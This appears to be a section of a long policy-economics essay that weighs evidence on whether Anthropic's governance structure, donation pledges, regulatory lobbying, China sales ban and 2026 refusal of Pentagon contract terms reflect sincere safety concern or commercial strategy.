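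| Provision | Who gains | Would a purely commercial founder want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors, who have more freedom to refuse a takeover | Possibly, since it costs little |
| Founders' 50.1% of the vote | Founders | Yes |
| Non-voting shares for partners | Founders and other voters | Yes, if the partners accept them |
| Trust's right to elect directors | Trustees | Probably not |
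| Committee's veto over the seventh director | Founders, if they control the committee | Yes |
| Employees' votes on certain matters | Employees | Perhaps, to keep staff loyal |

A sincere founder could also want every item in the table. A founder who feared that investors would force the release of a dangerous model would want to be able to outvote them. Sincere and commercial founders are therefore about equally likely to want the founders' special share, so it is almost no evidence of motive. The share also makes the other provisions' takeover protection nearly redundant, because no one can win a shareholder vote against the founders while they agree with each other.

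The Trust's right to elect directors is more revealing, because it takes power from the founders. They agreed to it by 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at only a few billion dollars, and until 2026 they had no extra votes of their own, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders took a real risk by giving trustees a future board majority in a company that might become enormous.

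Very few founders accept this risk, and even some who clearly worry about AI do not. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, created a body like the Trust when they founded their own companies. Suppose 20% of sincere founders would create one and only 5% of commercial founders would. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so seeing a founder create one would raise an outsider's estimate of sincerity from 50% to 80%. But these percentages are guesses, and the ratio should be lower if the founders expected from the start that they could overrule the Trust.

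### The pledges to give money away

Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $19.9 billion, so the seven would give away about $112 billion in total and keep about $4 billion each. The personal sacrifice is smaller than it appears, because few people could find much use for more than $4 billion.

In an ordinary company, founders who gave away most of their shares would also lose most of their votes. Anthropic's founders would keep 50.1% of the general vote even with only about 2% of the company's stock. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) proposed a similar arrangement for Mark Zuckerberg, with a new class of non-voting shares that would let him give away nearly all his wealth without losing control. It dropped the plan the next year after shareholders sued.

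Donors can usually revoke a public promise to give to charity. American courts sometimes enforce a pledge if a particular charity has relied on it, but a promise to give to good causes in general leaves no charity with a clear right to sue. The Giving Pledge, which many billionaires have signed, is, by its own description, a moral commitment and not a legal contract. Unless Anthropic's founders have signed something stronger, they could change their minds and lose only their reputations. They cannot take back shares they have already transferred to a charity or to a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charitable gifts.

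Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, they were worth about $70 billion, far more than the recruitment savings estimated earlier. Existing shareholders bore most of this cost, because new investors knew about the fund when they bought. Setting the shares aside is a stronger commitment than promising them, but if the company's board can change the fund's terms, it could still redirect any shares that have not reached an outside charity.

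If the founders and the company keep these promises, the gifts will probably cost them more than they bring in. That would be good evidence of generosity, but weaker evidence that they would slow down for safety. Founders who plan to give their shares away still have a reason to raise the share price, because a higher price would let them do more good with the proceeds.

### The case that the Trust is weak

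For years, critics complained that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust had real power, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. On 7 October, the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) called for the agreement to be published. Anthropic filed it with its prospectus later that month, which answered the complaint about secrecy but gave critics more details to object to. Gadinis argues that when trustees disagree with management, their only recourse is to replace directors, which takes effort, and that they may not be able to replace a majority. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could preserve the mission or compromise the trustees' independence.

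Fried replies that a limited trust may work better than a powerful one. He was speaking in June, when a supermajority of investors could still abolish the Trust. Because the trustees knew this, he expected them to push the company in a certain direction without going too far. OpenAI's directors had no such limit in 2023, and most of them lost their seats because they tried to use their full power. Fried's argument supports the Trust as a way to govern a company, but it also implies that the trustees will avoid the most expensive conflicts, from which outsiders would learn the most about Anthropic's motives.

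No publicly known decision by the Trust has lost Anthropic a sale or delayed a model. Fried called the structure untested, and the trustees' main visible acts have been to appoint directors. The trustees may have had more influence in private, since managers who expect them to object may drop a plan before anyone proposes it, but an outsider could not distinguish such influence from none.

The trustees have also been slow to use their power. According to loops, one of the Trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. This left three directors elected by the Trust and three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Amodei broke ties as chief executive, so the Trust had no majority on the board for about five months before the largest share sale in history.

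## Support for regulation and the ban on Chinese-owned customers

A law would restrain Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, which its Trust cannot do. A company that asks for regulation may therefore be accepting a burden or trying to impose one on its competitors. Anthropic has asked for regulation more persistently than the other large AI developers, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused it of doing so for commercial gain. Anthropic has also refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies and urged the US government to keep advanced chips out of China.

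### How a company can profit from a cost

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory of raising rivals' costs, in which a company can profit even if its own costs rise too. The rivals only have to charge more or sell less, not go out of business. Unlike a price war, this strategy does not require the company to lose money first.

Suppose a large AI developer has 10 million subscribers and several small ones have 500,000 each. The small developers charge $100 a year, which just covers their costs. The large one charges the same price but spends only $60 per subscriber, so it makes a profit of $400 million a year. A new law then requires every developer to spend $5 million a year on safety reports, or $10 per subscriber for a small developer and 50 cents for the large one. If the small developers raise their price to $110, the large one can do the same. If nobody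 cancels, it collects $100 million more and pays $5 million for the reports, so its profit rises by $95 million. Its profit still rises if it loses fewer than 1.9 million subscribers.

Now suppose the law exempts developers with fewer than a million subscribers. The small ones keep charging $100, so the large one cannot raise its price without losing customers to them, and it ends up $5 million worse off. So whether the large developer profits from the law depends mainly on who is exempt.

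Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described the politics behind such laws. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the ban because it gave them a day without legal competition. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI and cast some AI executives as the bootleggers. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, however. His theory explains how a rule wins enough support to pass, but observers cannot use it to determine which supporters are sincere, and a single company may well employ both sincere and self-interested supporters.

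### California's two bills

Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut the models down. In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand, and it opposed creating a new agency. Legislators accepted several of these requests. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

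In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, but omits the August letter in which the company endorsed the bill. A purely commercial developer would have made roughly the same requests that Anthropic made in July, since they reduced the company's own exposure. The letter is harder to explain by commercial interest, because Anthropic could have joined OpenAI, Meta and Google in objecting to the bill, or kept quiet. However, the endorsement was so hesitant that it did Anthropic little harm.

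Anthropic endorsed the next bill, SB 53, without such hesitation in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller companies that train models this large have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

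Compliance costs of $5 million a year, as in the example above, would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million, but SB 53 exempts a company that small from the expensive parts. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the cost would be 1% of sales. For Anthropic, at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would be less than a hundredth of 1%. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published safety frameworks, so the law required little that was new from them. SB 53 is therefore a poor example of raising rivals' costs, and supporting it was not much of a sacrifice.

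### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of advanced AI. Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is true of start-ups that build products on Claude, but Anthropic would gain if fewer start-ups trained competing models.

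Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has shifted policy towards its own interests and away from the public's. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules, no rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Sacks accuses Anthropic of nearly the opposite, seeking too much regulation. Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe could still be agenda-setting, whether or not the company believes them.

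The other big laboratories have mostly lobbied against regulation, which they should want if Sacks is right that big laboratories profit from it because they can absorb its fixed costs. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, and senators removed it from a budget bill 99 to 1. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws, and it later urged California to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with the state's own. In August 2025 Meta set up a political fund to back Californian candidates who favoured light regulation.

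This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it is not conclusive, because Anthropic may gain more from regulation than the others do. Anthropic markets itself as cautious, and strict safety rules could make it impossible to give models away, which Meta has relied on and Anthropic never has. OpenAI has also changed its position. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.

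Anthropic has also spent money to support its position, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and controls on chip exports. An opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised about $125 million from donors including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's gift was a real expense, but any company that expected to profit from the same policies could have made it.

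Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic's lobbying. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because these rules originated with big business. Both objections are about who writes the rules, and they would apply even to a company that believed every warning it gave.

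### Anthropic's draft law

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic then turned its proposals into a draft federal law and circulated it in Congress. *Politico* published the text on 16 October, and critics attacked the draft from two sides.

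24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, because it classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. He had a point about the threshold. An Nvidia H100 processor performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second and might rent for $2 an hour. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, so a well-funded start-up could cross the lower threshold. A revenue threshold like California's would address much of this objection.

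Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could have suspended one. Outside evaluators would have certified themselves and could have taken payment from the companies they checked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

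Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. It looked to Hashim as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting heavy rules and Hashim accuses it of wanting light ones, but a large commercial developer might want both in the same law. Routine evaluations are a fixed cost, which would burden small competitors most. The largest developers would lose the most money from a blocked release, which the draft made unlikely. Of everything Anthropic has proposed, this draft fits the cynical account best. Anthropic circulated it even though a stronger option, the FRONTIER Act, was available.

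An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* called the measures sensible policies that the company had promoted since June. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that congressional offices had asked what the proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's newer ideas were not ready to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and accepts that a bill need not be a company's ideal, but still considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a weak text as a starting point. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the section on state laws.

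### The November proposals

Six weeks later Amodei asked for much more, in the essay that also announced the pause in Anthropic's own training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that under his proposal, government agencies or evaluators they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Other evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wanted any federal law to "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules in most areas. He also opposed letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits.

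| Issue | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Work for the government or hold its licence |
| Power to block | Through a court, for imminent and very large risks | Through an administrative process, and during training too |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

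Amodei may have wanted this all along, or he may have been repairing relations with the safety researchers whose opinion Anthropic depends on. The elections in early November had also given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, which made strong rules more likely and a weak compromise less useful.

Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him as saying that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so most custom models would be exempt unless the law treated a slightly modified frontier model as a new one. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because people can download and alter them. An exemption that protects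 start-ups could therefore leave some dangerous systems unregulated.

The proposals could help Anthropic against its large competitors. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. A waiting period for every company would tend to keep the leader ahead. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators when it proposed requiring them, so its competitors would have had to change more.

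But Amodei's preferred way of slowing development could hurt the leading developer most. An agency would stop any model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. The leader would reach that level first and might have to wait while others caught up. Anthropic would benefit only if its safeguards were ready sooner than its competitors', which it may well expect. A cap on computing power, which Amodei had also considered, would not have rewarded better safeguards in this way.

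Supporting a law also costs a company much less than obeying it. If the November rules would cost Anthropic $10 billion, and its support raises their chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected cost of that support is $100 million. The company could recover part of this if the rules slowed its competitors too. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself but will do the rest of the pacing only if the whole industry does. A company could take this position because it sincerely cares about safety but fears losing to a careless competitor, or because it has commercial motives and a promise to slow down only if everyone else does is unlikely to cost it anything soon. Anthropic's proposals still go further than OpenAI's on this point. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on the same day, but Parekh notes that they didn't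 specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

American law cannot slow down Chinese developers, and Anthropic has tried to limit them in other ways. It already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use Claude through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by companies from China or other excluded countries, no matter where the customer operated.

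An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, in the low hundreds, and Amodei, its CEO, later said several hundred million. If the loss was $300 million a year, it was about 6% of Anthropic's revenue at the time, which was roughly $5 billion a year. Apple had far more at stake in China when it moved its customers' data there.

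Anthropic's loss was probably smaller than the lost revenue. Serving those customers would have used expensive computing power, so at a gross margin of 50%, $300 million of sales would have produced $150 million of gross profit. Anthropic was also short of processors that summer and had just introduced weekly limits for its heaviest users. If it could sell half of the freed capacity to other customers, the loss would have fallen to $75 million. The ban would then have broken even if it protected or attracted $150 million of other sales a year at the same margin.

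Anthropic itself named one way the ban could help its sales. Its announcement said that Chinese-controlled companies might help their country's military and intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American companies. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's later limits on using its Fable model to build rival models have a similar effect to the ban. The ban could also please officials in Washington, where Anthropic had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million that July.

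These benefits were uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The ban had evidently not stopped determined developers from copying Claude. It also gave Chinese competitors a marketing opportunity. Zhipu quickly offered Claude's customers free use of its own model if they switched.

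Amodei said in October 2025 that no other frontier developer had restricted sales in this way. OpenAI had blocked access from inside China the year before but had no comparable rule about ownership. A purely commercial company might have preferred the certain revenue to uncertain protection against copying, so the ban was probably a modest net sacrifice when Anthropic adopted it. The motive seems to have been opposition to the Chinese government's power. Amodei treats that opposition as part of AI safety, but someone could share it without worrying about AI escaping human control.

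### Chip export controls

Supporting export controls benefits Anthropic more, relative to what it sacrifices. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success drove down American technology shares, Amodei published an essay calling for stricter enforcement. He set aside whether DeepSeek threatened companies like Anthropic and argued that the controls could keep China from matching American AI and its military uses. His November 2026 essay still includes "holding the line on export controls" in its plan, alongside cooperation with China on safety.

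This is a nearly pure case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic sells no chips. Nvidia, which does, got about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China in its 2025 financial year. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would find it harder to train and run models that undercut Claude. Anthropic might also pay less for computing power, since the chips Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to buyers elsewhere. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a 1% price cut would save about $8 billion. However, existing contracts may fix many of the prices, and Anthropic also relies on chips from Google and Amazon.

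Nvidia mainly objects that the controls encourage China to build its own chips and give Huawei, its largest Chinese competitor, a protected market. Sacks has argued that selling American chips abroad keeps other countries dependent on American technology. In May 2025, after Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia said American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The next month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei called an outrageous lie. Nvidia's commercial interest is at least as obvious as Anthropic's, so neither company's forecast about China deserves much trust on its own.

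Amodei took some risk with Nvidia, a supplier that agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, he publicly compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But Nvidia was unlikely to turn away such a large customer, and Anthropic could save far more on computing than it was likely to lose by annoying Nvidia. The advocacy fits Amodei's stated beliefs, but a commercial rival of DeepSeek would have had good reason to say the same things.

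### The political price

The greatest harm to Anthropic from this advocacy may have been the hostility of the Trump administration. Trump called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". In June 2026, Anthropic, which had lobbied for export controls, had to send senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control aimed at Anthropic itself (Fortune, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had drawn attention to AI reform, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it. This harm is hard to separate from that of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had other causes. The hostility was also not total, since Lansing notes that Trump and Amodei dined together that September.

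Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", in a passage that Lansing quotes. It also says that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors", the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) relays Axios's conclusion that the company had no plans to change its behaviour.

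A company is much more likely to be sued for leaving a risk out of its prospectus than for including an unlikely one. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought a political backlash was possible, but not whether its managers expected the advocacy to lose money overall.

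Anthropic's conduct after October 2025 is more informative. When it commented on SB 1047 in 2024, Joe Biden was president and supporting some regulation carried little political risk. After Sacks's attack, Anthropic knew the White House resented its lobbying, but it still gave $20 million to the other side four months later. Abandoning its position would also have hurt the company, because many of its employees had joined on the promise that it would seek regulation. But a purely commercial company would at least have been tempted to keep quiet while its opponents held the presidency and Congress. By the time Amodei made his November proposals, the Democrats had won Congress and the same advocacy was much safer.

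## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term that would have let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The company's lobbying had already annoyed the Trump administration, but this refusal led the administration to punish it openly. A day later, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The day after that, Claude was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The two sides then went to court, which made some of their private correspondence public.

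### From a $200 million contract to a federal ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

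In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each. Amodei considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, although he thought they might one day be critical to national defence and had offered to help with the research. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either use.

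Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest compromise contained "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

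Trump announced the federal ban about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Congress had created the designation to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Amodei said the government had never before applied it to an American company.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said existing law, its technical safeguards and its staff would prevent mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans. Musk's xAI had already signed, and Google was close to a deal, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Common Dreams.

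### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government had justified the measures only with a four-page memo, and its lawyers had largely abandoned the main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it. Two days after writing the memo, the Pentagon official Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

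The other case went to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which upheld a parallel designation two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

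On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

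For now, the Pentagon's designation under one law is in force, and Lin's ruling blocks the other measures. The two courts had split the same way in April. MeriTalk explained then that Anthropic could not sell to the Pentagon and contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work. It said other agencies could still buy Claude, and contractors could use it for other work.

The courts' disagreement affects how much of the damage to attribute to Anthropic's refusal itself. The D.C. Circuit traced the designation to the contract terms that Anthropic rejected, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). If so, a quiet refusal would have done just as much damage. If Lin is right, most of the damage came from refusing in public, and a quiet refusal might have lost Anthropic little more than the contract, though it would not have attracted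 any new users either.

### Who should decide

Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who compared Anthropic with Apple, objected to the refusal in his essay *Anthropic and Alignment*. He discussed the essay in a conversation republished by a16z, Andreessen's investment firm. Like Anthropic, he dislikes mass surveillance, but he thinks Congress should be the one to forbid it. Voters can remove a president or a legislator, but Amodei isn't accountable to anyone they elect. Amodei has also compared advanced AI chips to nuclear weapons. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, no government will let a private company decide how the state may use it.

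Anthropic replies that it never claimed that power. Amodei wrote that choosing contractors was the Pentagon's right, and he repeatedly offered in private to help it move to another supplier. When a company declines to sell a product for one purpose, the government can still buy it elsewhere, as the Pentagon did within hours. The military had worked under the same two limits since 2024 without complaint. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, called Hegseth's order to contractors "attempted corporate murder" and joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

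One piece of evidence favours Thompson. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

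Thompson questions whether Anthropic had the right to insist on its limits, and someone could accept his objection and still believe that Amodei was sincere. But his argument suggests that Anthropic should have expected the government to react harshly.

### What the refusal cost

In March, three Anthropic executives gave the courts sworn estimates of the damage. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the estimates, which cannot be added together because their categories overlap.

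| What was at risk | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | The Pentagon cancels it |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Expected at once |
| All public-sector business | More than $500 million a year | Defence contractors cut ties |
| The whole company's 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Many customers fear any link with Anthropic |

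The first loss, $100 million a year, was about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in mid-February. The ban on Chinese-owned customers had cost about 6%. But Anthropic also lost a fast-growing market. Its annualised public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January, and it expected this business to reach several billion dollars within five years.

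Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, estimated the company's losses in a declaration reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. He expected it to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 if customers stopped using Claude in their Pentagon work alone. If they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts, he expected it to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar firms. A major investor had also told him that the Pentagon was contacting companies in its portfolio about their use of Claude. This was a serious threat because Anthropic had already needed more than $60 billion of outside capital.

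The executives had a legal reason to stress the danger, because a company asking a court for emergency relief must show harm that money could not later repair. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had told customers the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Four days later it told the courts it might lose billions. Both statements could be true, since customers can leave out of fear even if the law lets them stay, but each suited its audience.

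The specific deals that the executives named add up to about $300 million. Anthropic lost $100 million in expected revenue when a partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million were disrupted. One customer paused a $15 million contract and another halved a $10 million one. Most of this was business Anthropic hoped for but had not yet signed, and some customers may have come back after Lin suspended the ban.

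The broad ban lasted only four weeks, so Anthropic probably never lost the billions that Rao feared. It did lose the Pentagon's business, and by early October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other parts of the government stayed interested, and in April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's new model. In its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, Anthropic still warns of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends.

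### What it brought in

The first benefit was public attention. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude's app rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, when people deleted ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Anthropic said that sign-ups broke its record every day that week, that its free users had grown by more than 60% since January, and that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

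The last two figures include almost two months of growth before the refusal. Claude was outside Apple's top 100 free apps in late January but spent most of February in the top 20, helped by a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. The two-day jump in downloads is better evidence of the dispute's effect, although it does not measure how many of the new users stayed or paid.

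Revenue growth is even harder to attribute to the dispute. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in mid-February and more than $30 billion in early April. At its pre-dispute pace, it would have reached about $24 billion by April. The dispute can explain at most part of the remaining $6 billion or so, because businesses were also rapidly adopting Claude for programming. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled to over 1,000 in the same period, but large companies rarely choose a supplier within a few weeks because of a news story. On 4 March, The Information reported that Anthropic had narrowed OpenAI's lead in revenue, which was too soon for the refusal to be the main reason.

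Even so, subscriptions could have covered the $150 million that Anthropic expected to lose in Pentagon contracts. That would have taken 625,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Replacing $3 billion would have taken 12.5 million subscribers.

Anthropic also gained standing among the researchers it competes to hire. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same two limits. Some filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Lin's order mentions a brief from 38 employees of large AI companies. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. Max Schwarzer, a senior OpenAI researcher, announced the same week that he was joining Anthropic, but the reasons he gave were that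 he wanted to return to hands-on research and work with people he respected there. One resignation and one move are too few to measure an effect on recruitment.

### What Anthropic could have foreseen

Keeping existing employees was a more predictable benefit, since some would probably have left if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. If each departure costs $500,000, as assumed earlier, losing 150 people would have cost $75 million. At a gross margin of 50%, that equals the profit on $150 million of Pentagon contracts. A purely profit-seeking Anthropic might therefore have refused if it expected to lose only the contracts.

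But Hegseth had threatened much more. At the 24 February meeting, he said he would stop Anthropic from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it or any other agency, according to an account the government did not dispute. Amodei mentioned the supply-chain threat in his statement two days later, so he knew about it when he refused.

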